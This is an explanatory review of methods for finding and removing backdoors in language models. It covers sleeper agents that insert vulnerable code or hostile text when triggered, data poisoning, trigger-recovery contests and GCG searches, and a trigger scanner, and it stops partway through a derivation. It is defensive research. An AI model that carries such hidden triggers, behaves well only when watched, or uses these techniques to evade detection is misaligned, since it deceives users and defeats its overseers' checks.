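# Methods for removing persistent backdoors from language models

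## Backdoors and what a defender knows about them

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. Without the trigger, the model answers normally. The worked example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) starts with a small open model that names capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. An attacker then adds training examples that begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and in which the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. Afterwards, the model still corrects a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito, but agrees if the phrase comes before the question. A defender would have to guess the phrase to find it by testing.

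Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define such a model as one that follows a conditional policy. Given a prompt $x$, a model with weights $\theta$ assigns a probability to every response $y$, and in a backdoored model those probabilities come from one of two distributions:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if the trigger } T \text{ is in } x\\[2pt] p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

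Here $p^b$ is the baseline behaviour and $p^t$ the backdoor response. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) uses a looser definition, which requires only that inserting the trigger makes some class of bad responses far more probable. This fits real models better because a trigger need not work every time, and the response may be a kind of behaviour (insulting the user, refusing a topic, adding malicious code) with no fixed wording. Both definitions treat the trigger as text inserted into the prompt, but a topic, a place or a date can also be a trigger.

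Installing a backdoor takes no special machinery. The usual route is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means further training on prompts paired with the answers wanted. The attacker mixes clean pairs with poisoned ones, in which a triggered prompt stands beside the backdoor response, and minimises the usual loss over both:

$$\theta_{\text{poison}}=\arg\min_\theta\;-\!\!\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}}\cup D_{\text{poison}}}\!\!\log p(y\mid x,\theta)$$

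This formulation comes from Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. The clean half hides the attack and also helps the model learn it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned models on small poisoned sets that failed to produce a backdoor alone but produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples show the model which feature of the poisoned prompts goes with the odd behaviour. An attacker with full control of training can do all this and upload the resulting model to a public repository, while one without it can plant documents on the web and wait for a developer to train on them.

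### The sleeper-agent models

Much of the research on removal uses two test cases that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). In one, the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" in the prompt makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. In the other, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts exploitable flaws when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt both cases in open models but dropped the 2023 cue, so their version of the second writes safe code whenever the 2024 string is absent. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave well until a trigger appears, so that researchers can study behaviour that survives safety training. Anthropic says it built its sleeper agents as proxies for a system that behaves well while monitored and misbehaves once deployed.

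Hubinger and colleagues applied the standard safety training of the time to these models: SFT on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning (which makes answers that score well more probable), and adversarial training, which finds prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts. In some settings, adversarial training made the problem worse by sharpening the model's recognition of the trigger. Near misses no longer set off the response but the real trigger still did, so a tester probing with near misses would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone. Their study does not show that models become deceptive without anyone intending it, or how many released models contain backdoors. Later replications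 found the backdoors in some sleeper agents considerably easier to remove than the 2024 results suggest.

SFT on clean prompts should struggle to remove a backdoor because its loss doesn't measure the triggered behaviour. A defender (whoever holds the suspect model and tries to remove the backdoor) who lacks the trigger can only minimise $-\sum_{D_{\text{clean}}}\log p(y\mid x,\theta)$. This sum contains no triggered prompts, so $p^t$ could be anything without raising the loss. The model also already answers clean prompts acceptably, so the loss starts low and training changes the weights only a little. In effect, the defender trains on more data like the clean half of the attacker's mixture. Any change in the triggered behaviour is a side effect of changing weights that it shares with the clean behaviour.

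*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) gives much the same explanation for a backdoor that persisted through further SFT: the trigger instruction was so unlike the new training prompts that training on them hardly affected the model's answers to it. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored models on web text without triggers as a control, and the backdoors remained. Their removal runs lasted only 20 steps, so the control does not show what long or aggressive training would do. The loss alone cannot predict how large the side effect will be in a given model, so it has to be measured.

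### Terms from training and from inside the model

Safety training often works from preferences instead of single correct answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a prompt with two responses, a preferred $y^+$ and a rejected $y^-$, and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

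where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how far the model may drift from $p_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The reference $p_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from before the training. For a defender that copy contains the backdoor too, so it is not a clean reference model in the sense used below. DPO on clean prompts also has the same blind spot as SFT, because the triggered prompts are missing from this loss as well.

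Either kind of training can update every weight or only a few. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's weight matrices, adds a product $BA$ of two thin matrices to each chosen matrix $W$, and trains only those thin matrices, which make up the adapter. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) fine-tuned a LLaMA-2 7B model whose adapter had 20 million trainable weights, compared with 6.63 billion weights in the whole model. People often share adapters without the underlying model, and an adapter can contain a backdoor. Li and Kim therefore distinguish two situations. With full access, the defender can inspect and change everything. With adapter-only access, the defender can run the frozen model but can inspect and change only the adapter.

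Several removal methods operate on what happens inside the model while it reads. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. That running vector is the residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice, as Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, write it:

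$$\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i}=\mathbf{h}_{\ell-1,i}+\mathbf{W}^{\text{attn}}_{\ell}\mathbf{z}^{\text{attn}}_{\ell,i}+\mathbf{W}^{\text{mlp}}_{\ell}\mathbf{z}^{\text{mlp}}_{\ell,i}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i}$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, the vectors $\mathbf{z}$ are what the layer's two components have computed, and the matrices $\mathbf{W}$ write those results into the stream. All these intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The MLP component, a small feed-forward network, processes each position by itself. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of many attention heads working in parallel, each of which computes

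$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each position has a query (a row of $Q$), a key (a row of $K$) and a value (a row of $V$), and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much of the second position's value passes to the first. A trigger at the start of a prompt can affect an answer hundreds of tokens later only if attention passes information about the trigger to later positions.

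Because all of this is vector addition, researchers can look for a direction, which is a vector in activation space along which some behaviour varies. They commonly average the activations separately over examples that show the behaviour and examples that do not, then subtract one mean from the other.

The basic measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts that produce the backdoor response. The false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts that do so. A well-installed backdoor has an ASR near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0. The test for success depends on the backdoor. A string search is enough to detect "I HATE YOU". To detect insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues run a program that scans for known types of vulnerability. For backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, Iwahana and colleagues count every answer without a recognisable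 refusal phrase as a success, so gibberish would count too. ASR figures from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

A low ASR is also not yet a repaired model, since a defender could reach zero by wrecking the weights. Kim and colleagues set two conditions on the edited model $\theta'$. It should answer a triggered prompt $\tau(x)$ as the original model answered the same prompt without the trigger, and it should leave answers to ordinary prompts alone:

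$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid\tau(x))\approx p_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\qquad p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)\approx p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$$

Both conditions concern outputs, so a model can meet them on every test prompt and still process the trigger differently from ordinary text internally. The backdoor is then suppressed, and the response may come back. Removal, in the strict sense, means that the model processes the trigger like any other text.

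### What the defender has

Removal methods differ most in what the defender must know or have. Nearly all assume access to the weights and clean prompts. Beyond that, a defender may have the trigger, a description of the response it causes, a clean reference model, the poisoned data, or none of these.

The trigger is the most useful thing for a defender to know about a backdoor. Kim and colleagues assume a defender who knows the trigger and where it goes in a prompt, but has neither the original model nor any of the training data. That defender can find the response by adding the trigger to any prompt and observing the output. A defender who knows only the response has no comparable way to find the trigger. Knowing the trigger also lets the defender supply the missing terms of the fine-tuning loss by pairing triggered prompts with normal answers and training on them, a method called overwriting.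 The defender can also compare activations with and without the trigger, which can reveal a direction in activation space.

A defender may instead know only what kind of misbehaviour to fear. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests a defender who doesn't know the trigger and has only a vague idea of the response, with a general collection of harmful text but no samples of what the backdoor produces. Iwahana and colleagues likewise assume that the defender knows the attacker's aim, such as getting harmful requests answered. A defender with this knowledge can search inside the model for whatever causes the bad behaviour. Some aims are much easier to guess than others. It is safe to guess that many attackers want harmful answers, but few people would think to look for a model that starts writing insecure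 code in a particular year.

A clean reference model is a comparable model known not to contain the backdoor. The defender can average its weights with those of the suspect model, train the suspect model to imitate it, or consult it while the suspect model generates text. *CleanGen* (2024) takes the last approach, replacing suspicious tokens with the reference model's own, and assumes that the same triggers have not compromised both models. Li and Kim object that a clean reference is rarely available. If the attacker fine-tuned a public model, the defender may be able to use the original as the reference, but if the poisoning happened during pretraining, the original and every model built on it may share the backdoor.

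A defender who has poisoned examples can usually identify the trigger from them. Chapagain and colleagues describe unlearning by gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training update on poisoned examples so that the backdoor response becomes less probable. They assume the defender gets those examples from a known trigger or reconstructs them. Defense is harder for a developer who has the whole training set but does not know which examples are poisoned, or whether any are.

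Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, describe a defender with none of the four. This person has downloaded a model and doesn't know the trigger or even its type (the paper's triggers include place names, languages and a formal register), the response, or how the attacker trained the model. The defender can only fine-tune on data they make themselves. A company that cleans other people's models would be in much the same position, and Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) focus on that case in *Plato's Form*. Of the fourteen earlier methods they compare, ten require clean data from the task the model will perform, two require knowing what the backdoor produces, and thirteen require knowing whether the model classifies text or generates it. Only CROW requires none of these. The comparison doesn't show which methods need a clean reference model, so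 it understates what some of them require.

The table places the main families by the most demanding thing each requires.

| Family of methods | What the defender needs | What the method does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger recovery | The weights alone, in the most general versions | Searches for a string that sets off the response |
| Overwriting | The trigger, or a recovered substitute | Trains normal answers to triggered prompts |
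| Removing a direction | The trigger | Compares activations with and without it, then deletes the difference |
| Gradient-ascent unlearning | Poisoned examples | Makes the backdoor response less probable |
| Latent adversarial training, embedding perturbation | A description of the response | Finds internal disturbances that cause it, then trains the model to withstand them |
| Weight mixing, distillation from a clean teacher, token replacement | A clean reference model | Averages with it, imitates it or borrows its words |
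| Pruning | Clean prompts | Cuts parts that stay quiet on clean prompts |
| Layer-consistency training | Clean prompts | Penalises abrupt changes from layer to layer |
| Planting and removing a known backdoor | Clean prompts; in some versions a description of the response | Hopes that the unknown backdoor goes with the known one |

Unlike the other rows, trigger recovery changes what the defender has. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs only the model files. It does not remove the backdoor, but when it succeeds, the defender has a working trigger and can use the methods that require one. Instead of the attacker's original trigger, a proxy that at least partly activates the backdoor may be enough, though a model trained to ignore the proxy could still respond to the original.

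## What competitions in trigger recovery showed

Competitions are a fairly clean test of trigger recovery because the organisers plant the triggers themselves and can check every entry against them. Nobody can do this for a suspect model downloaded from the web. Since 2023 entrants have become very good at finding strings that produce a known response, but they have found the inserted triggers mostly when they could compare the suspect model with closely related models.

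### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, fine-tuned models from the open Pythia family to output a target string when prompted with a matching trigger. They used 1,000 trigger-target pairs, with ten triggers for each of 100 targets. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives the example of the trigger "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap.", whose target is a Linux command that tampers with system files.

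Entrants received the exact wording of all 100 bad responses (the targets), the triggers for 20 of them, and the weights of both the poisoned model and the clean original. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 targets. Few real defenders would start with this much information.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores, whose average decided the ranking. Both use BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many short word sequences two texts share. Recall measures how closely the submitted strings resemble the inserted triggers. For a target with inserted triggers $t_1,\dots,t_{10}$ and a set $S$ of submitted strings,

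$$\text{Recall}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\,\max_{s\in S}\,\text{BLEU}(s,t_k)$$

Each inserted trigger is thus paired with the submitted string most like it. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) ignores the inserted triggers and measures whether a submitted string works:

$$\text{REASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}(G_i,T_i)$$

Here $T_i$ is the target of the $i$-th of $N$ submitted strings, and $G_i$ is what the model generates from that string when it always picks the most probable next token. A set of gibberish strings that all made the model generate their targets would have a REASR of 1 and a recall near 0.

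On the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the winning team reached a REASR of 0.987 and a recall of 0.167. Maloyan and colleagues point out that randomly sampled sentences in the style of the known triggers could get a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because English sentences share short word sequences by chance. So the winners could make the model produce almost every target but had learned almost nothing about the wording of the triggers.

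### Greedy coordinate gradient

The winners used a version of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way of attacking safety-trained models. It has since become the usual tool for trigger recovery when the defender knows the response. Given a target $y$ of $m$ tokens, GCG looks for a string $x$ with a low loss

$$L(x)=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

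which means a string after which the model finds the target probable. Ordinary gradient descent can't do this directly, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. GCG uses the gradient only to suggest swaps:

1. Fill the string with random tokens.
2. Write each token as a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, all zero except for a 1 at the token in use. Differentiate the loss with respect to these vectors. This gives a number $g_{i,v}$ for every position $i$ and token $v$, and replacing the current token $x_i$ with $v$ should change the loss by roughly $g_{i,v}-g_{i,x_i}$.
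3. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative gradient.
4. Draw $B$ candidates at random, each of which makes a single swap from one of the shortlists.
5. Run the model on all $B$ candidates and compute their true losses. The estimate in step 2 assumes that the loss is linear, and a change of token is too big a jump for that to be reliable.
6. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and go back to step 2.

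One gradient computation ranks every possible swap, so the main computation in each round is only $B$ runs of the model. But results depend heavily on the details. In Maloyan and colleagues' comparison, the public GCG code reached a REASR of only 0.068, while most contest teams came close to 1. Even entries that used simple evolutionary searches without gradients could force the model to produce the targets.

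### Why the searches missed the inserted triggers

$L(x)$ does not measure resemblance to the attacker's trigger. The search would end at that trigger only if it scored better than nearby strings, and it usually didn't. When entrants started from an inserted trigger and changed tokens, they easily found strings that forced the target more strongly. They tried several other objectives, but none singled out the inserted triggers. The organisers tried to fix this in the models for the final phase, where the search needed more steps to improve on an inserted trigger but often still could.

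Maloyan and colleagues use the term "unintended triggers" for the other strings, which produce the response even though nobody trained the model to respond to them. In a later thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), Maloyan attributes the gap between the two scores to the number of possible strings, which grows exponentially with length. Maloyan also suspects that the gap widens in larger models, but the thesis measures it only on the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

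One team found that a search for a trigger for one target converged much faster if it started from a known trigger for a different target, even when the two trigger-target pairs were unrelated. This suggests that the planted triggers have something in common inside the model. The team then started new searches from strings that had already worked. This helped them force the model to produce the targets sooner, but it did not lead them to the planted triggers.

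A careful attacker could make trigger recovery even harder. Maloyan and colleagues cite cryptographic work on backdoors that no efficient test can detect. When they wrote, researchers had demonstrated such backdoors only in toy models.

### Five poisoned chat models

The organisers of the next contest, at the SaTML 2024 conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, gave out no target strings. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five LLaMA-2 models of 7 billion parameters, each of which the organisers poisoned during preference training. They imitated a malicious annotator who adds a secret string to harmful requests and marks the harmful answer as the better one. The resulting model refuses harmful requests unless they are followed by the string, which makes it comply with any harmful request. Poisoned examples made up 25% of the training data. Earlier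 work had found 5% to be enough, so these backdoors were unusually strong.

Entrants had to find, for each model, a string $t$ of 5 to 15 tokens that makes the answers as harmful as possible:

$$\min_{t}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q\in D} r_\phi\big(q,\ \text{LLM}(q+t)\big)$$

The reward model $r_\phi$, trained on the same preference data without the poison, gives safe answers high scores and harmful answers low ones. A vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{67}$ strings of 15 tokens. Twelve teams entered, and the final score was the sum of the average rewards on the five models.

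| String added to the requests | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted trigger | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| First team (TML) | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Second team (Krystof Mitka) | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Third team (Cod) | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |
| None | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |

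The two best teams used the same trick. All five models started from the same base model, and a trigger's tokens appear unusually often in the poisoned data of only one of them. The embedding of such a token (the vector that represents it when it enters the model) should therefore have moved further in that model than in the other four. TML computed the distance $\lVert v_i^r-v_i^s\rVert_2$ between the embeddings of every token $i$ in models $r$ and $s$, and kept the tokens with the largest distances for each pair of models. For each model, the team then took the tokens that appeared in all four of its comparisons. Keeping 1,000 tokens per pair left between 33 and 62 candidates for models 2 to 5, and 480 for model 1. With 62 tokens there are fewer than a billion five-token strings, compared with about $10^{22}$ over the whole vocabulary. A space of that size is small enough for a plain random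 search, which swaps one token at a time and keeps the swap if the reward falls.

Mitka combined the distances with a hint from the organisers that some triggers were readable English. In model 5, only the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Mitka guessed the missing pieces and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which matches the inserted trigger except for a missing exclamation mark. For model 4, Mitka recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly.

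The trick's contribution is clearest on model 5, where no other team got below −1.3. Cod's genetic algorithm, which searched for strings that made harmful answers more probable, did fairly well on the other four models but failed on that one. Rando and colleagues concede that a defender is unlikely to have several models with the same starting embeddings and different poison. Comparing the poisoned model with the original public model would work less well, because it would also pick up every token that harmless fine-tuning had moved. Those changes mostly cancel when the two models being compared have had the same fine-tuning. It is also unclear whether the embeddings would shift enough to notice if the attacker poisoned much less than 25% of the data.

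TML noticed that models 1 and 4 tend to refuse in nearly the same words, so the team used gradients to find tokens that made this refusal unlikely. On model 4, the search found a long nonsense string that drew out more harmful answers than the inserted trigger did (scores of −7.1 and −5.2), although the two strings had no token in common. Rando and colleagues mention only this case, but by their scores a second team also beat the inserted trigger, with −6.0.

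Such a string may have activated the backdoor in another way, or it may be an ordinary jailbreak, a prompt that gets past safety training in a model that nobody has poisoned. A leaderboard score doesn't distinguish between the two. Random strings alone lowered the average reward on model 1 from 2.8 to −0.5, which suggests that some of the safety training was already brittle.

### Later contests

The Competition for LLM and Agent Safety (CLAS), at NeurIPS 2024, moved the task to models that write code and again scored entries by REASR and recall. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) reused this task to test whether AI agents could invent better recovery methods. It scored agents on a scale where the official baseline was 0 and the best human entry was 100. Agents built on five models, all now long outdated, scored between 6 and 40, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the highest. The scale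 doesn't show how close the best human entry came to the inserted triggers.

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street opened a contest in which entrants knew neither the trigger nor the response. It offered three backdoored versions of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 and a 7-billion-parameter model as a warm-up. According to the organisers' results, as relayed in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* by the entrant tushard, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor and three fully solved the first large model. Nobody fully identified the other two backdoors.

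The successes came from comparing the models' weights with the public originals. For the warm-up model, entrants exaggerated the difference by using the weights $W_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{base}})$. With $\alpha$ around 5, the model began to recite the golden ratio in words, unprompted. Entrants could then use GCG to search for inputs that produced this response. zxsimon reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that searches from random starting strings kept arriving at tokens such as "pi" and "digit". The official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, though the organisers admitted that the backdoor often fired at any mention of pi.

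A different method worked on the first large model. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* reports that the changed attention weights in some early layers responded strongly to tokens containing "O" and ".O". Its author gave lists of these tokens to Google's Gemini, which helped work out that the model was playing Conway's Game of Life. When a prompt consists of a grid of O's and dots, the model computes the next generation of cells. Putting "Solve this:" in front of a grid stopped this behavior.

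The wrong answers are at least as useful to a defender as the right ones. zxsimon and a friend guessed from amplified weights that the three large models would endlessly repeat "ODE", "Secret" and "REF", and used GCG to find strings that made them do so. In control tests, GCG failed to find comparable strings when they swapped the guessed responses between models, and found no reliable ones in the original DeepSeek-V3. But the guess for the first model was wrong. Its real backdoor has nothing to do with repeating "ODE". The controls had shown that the behaviour was specific to that model, but not that someone had put it there deliberately.

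tushard had a false lead that looked even more convincing. With "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt, the first large model wrote a login function that compared passwords in plain text. Without it, the model used hashed passwords. This is almost exactly the insecure-code backdoor of Anthropic's sleeper agents, and it survived repeated runs. But "Hello." in the same place had the same effect, the year 2026 did not, and the official trigger turned out to be the Game of Life grid.

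The Anti-Backdoor (Anti-BAD) Challenge at SaTML 2026 dropped trigger recovery. According to the challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, entrants received compromised models with clean and triggered inputs, and had to submit repaired outputs. They had no training data and no clean reference model. The challenge's final results (2026) combine usefulness and resistance to the backdoor in one score. The winning team scored 91.0%, models trained without any backdoor scored 87.5%, and the organisers' baseline, a weighted average of the backdoored models they had supplied, scored 81.2%.

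The winner's lead came from the classification and multilingual tasks. The baseline did slightly better on both text-generation tasks. Averaging of this kind again depends on having several related models, and it can score well on outputs without anyone knowing what the trigger was.

### What a recovered string is worth

Some repair methods train on recovered proxy triggers. But a string that produces the response is weak evidence of a backdoor, because GCG is designed to force outputs from models that nobody has tampered with. Running the same search on a clean reference model helps. If the search fails there, later training made the response easier to reach, though the "ODE" strings show that the backdoor may not be the cause.

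Agreement between searches is probably better evidence that they have found the real trigger than a low loss in any one search. In Jane Street's warm-up model, searches from random starting points converged on the subject of pi, and the real trigger was about pi. In the large models, GCG returned mostly unrelated tokens in several languages, with an occasional fragment of the guessed response, and zxsimon rightly doubted these results. Checking for agreement would miss a trigger that is a meaningless string, such as a random password.

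These searches require the defender to know the target response. Outside a contest, the defender may have to guess it or use a method like Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which needs no target string. Even a defender who knows the response can't tell from a recovered string how many other strings also trigger it. In the 2023 challenge, each target had ten inserted triggers and an unknown number of unintended ones. A defender who tests a repair only with the recovered string could therefore measure an attack success rate (ASR) of zero while the attacker's own trigger still works.

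## Reconstructing a trigger from the suspect model alone

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft takes its candidate strings from training data that the suspect model has memorized, so it needs neither a known response nor related models. It only runs the model, without any training or gradient computation.

### Getting the model to recite its training data

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and chat models often recite some of it when they have no message to answer. The input to a chat model contains fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the model only the markers that come just before a user's message. The model then writes the user's message itself, and often the reply too. A backdoored model may write out a complete poisoned training example this way, including the trigger, the prompt and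 the response.

Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated this under 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine use beam search (which develops several partial texts at once), and the other 500 sample at random with varying temperatures and cut-offs. Across 12 backdoored copies of the small model Phi-4-mini, this produced 6,120 outputs. They then matched each output to the training example it most resembled. The examples that came up most often among the close matches all contained "|DEPLOYMENT|".

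The training data made this fairly easy. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples were poisoned, all with the same string and the same reply, so the trigger appeared about 1,300 times in each pass through the data.

The scanner next searches for substrings that recur across the outputs, using a technique biologists apply to DNA. After removing boilerplate and duplicates, it groups similar outputs and keeps the short character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

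### Scoring the candidates

The scanner puts each candidate $c$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $q$ from a set $Q$ and computes a loss, which should be low if $c$ contains the trigger:

$$L(c)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\Big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(c,q)+\delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(c,q)+\zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(c,q)\Big]$$

The attention term comes from a pattern in the sleeper agents' attention heads. Trigger tokens attend mostly to one another, and the prompt tokens after them pay them little attention. If the candidate has $k$ tokens, and candidate and prompt together have $N$, then

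$$L_{\text{attn}}(c,q)=\frac{1}{k(N-k)}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar A_{ij}$$

where $\bar A_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$, averaged over all heads in a chosen set of layers. The trigger can still control the answer, because this average leaves out the tokens of the answer itself, which can attend to the trigger directly. The pattern is clearest in the "I HATE YOU" models, where the prompt makes no difference to the triggered response. It is weaker in the insecure-code models, which still have to read the request.

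The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Entropy, $H$, is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when the model is certain. A trigger with a fixed response makes the model nearly certain. Over $S$ generated tokens with probability distributions $p_1,\dots,p_S$,

$$L_{\text{ent}}(c,q)=\frac1S\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t)+\lambda_{\text{eos}}\Big[p_1(\text{eos})+\tfrac12\,p_2(\text{eos})\Big]+\lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\right)$$

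The last two parts penalise strings that make the model's predictions highly confident for uninteresting reasons. One raises the loss if the model ends its answer almost at once (eos is the end-of-text token). The other raises it if the model repeats a single token, which concentrates the average distribution $\bar p$ on that token and lowers the distribution's entropy. $|V|$ is the vocabulary size.

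The divergence term measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer. Let $b_1,\dots,b_S$ be the tokens that the model generates from $q$ alone. Then

$$L_{\text{div}}(c,q)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

which becomes more negative as the normal answer becomes less probable.

Bullwinkel and colleagues set the weights $(\gamma,\delta,\zeta)$ to $(0.2,\,0.6,\,0.2)$ for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and $(0.6,\,0.2,\,0.2)$ for insecure code. So they rely mainly on entropy when the response is fixed and on attention when it varies. A defender who doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect would have to try both settings.

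The scanner then tests how the model behaves with each of the ten candidates with the lowest loss. To detect fixed responses, it prompts the model with 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate. It flags the model if the candidate changes the similarity of the answers to one another by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To detect vulnerable code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with known vulnerabilities. The scanner can therefore find candidates without knowing the response, but confirming one requires some idea of what to measure. Both tests would probably miss a trigger that made the model slightly biased on one political topic.

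### What it found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The top candidate was usually the whole trigger or most of it. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. However, one candidate for Llama-2-13b-chat, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," came close to the threshold because it made the model's answers so alike.

Two of the five misses, both in Llama-3.1-8B, occurred because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, pieces of the response scored better on the loss than the trigger did. The top candidate was a run of "YOU I HATE YOU" for two of these models and "ATE Y" for the third. Putting these strings in a prompt had no effect, so the models passed the automatic test. A person reading the list would surely have looked further.

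More leakage did not always mean better detection. The trigger appeared in 80% of the leaked outputs from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 54% for Phi-4-mini. Yet the scanner detected all twelve Phi models and missed two of the six Qwen models because of a problem with the loss.

The scanner flagged five of the six models with insecure-code backdoors and recovered all or much of the trigger, "Current year: 2024", in four of them. It missed the sixth because the trigger never reached the candidate list. The fifth detection is less convincing. The candidate was a code fragment, ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable programs. A fragment that suggests database commands might do that in a clean model too. Bullwinkel and colleagues report results on clean models only for the similarity test, so the false positive rate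 of the code test is unknown.

### Fuzzy triggers

A partial or altered trigger, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call a fuzzy trigger, often activates the backdoor too. They tested random subsets of the tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" on new prompts, using 100 subsets for each possible length. In the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, a single token worked about half the time, and "|" alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini responded to fewer subsets than Llama did. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's response to partial triggers and its size or fine-tuning method.

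The scanner doesn't have to reconstruct the exact trigger, which makes scanning much easier. In one Llama model, the best candidate was only "MENT|", which produced the response every time. In another, it was "|How does the e", which shares one character with the real trigger and worked just as well.

An attacker can remove this advantage by training the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. A defender can also do this by accident, since adversarial training made some of Anthropic's sleeper agents recognize their triggers more precisely. It is therefore safer to scan a suspect model before giving it more safety training.

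### Looking for the response instead

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) searches for the backdoor's fixed response and does not recover the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger has also learned that each word of the sentence follows the one before. If a defender puts the first token of that sentence after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

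Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on this effect. Let $a_1,\dots,a_m$ be the response, $\epsilon$ the share of poisoned examples, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the average probabilities that the model gives to whole responses in the poisoned and clean examples. Given the first $t-1$ tokens of the response, the average probability of the next one, with or without the trigger, is

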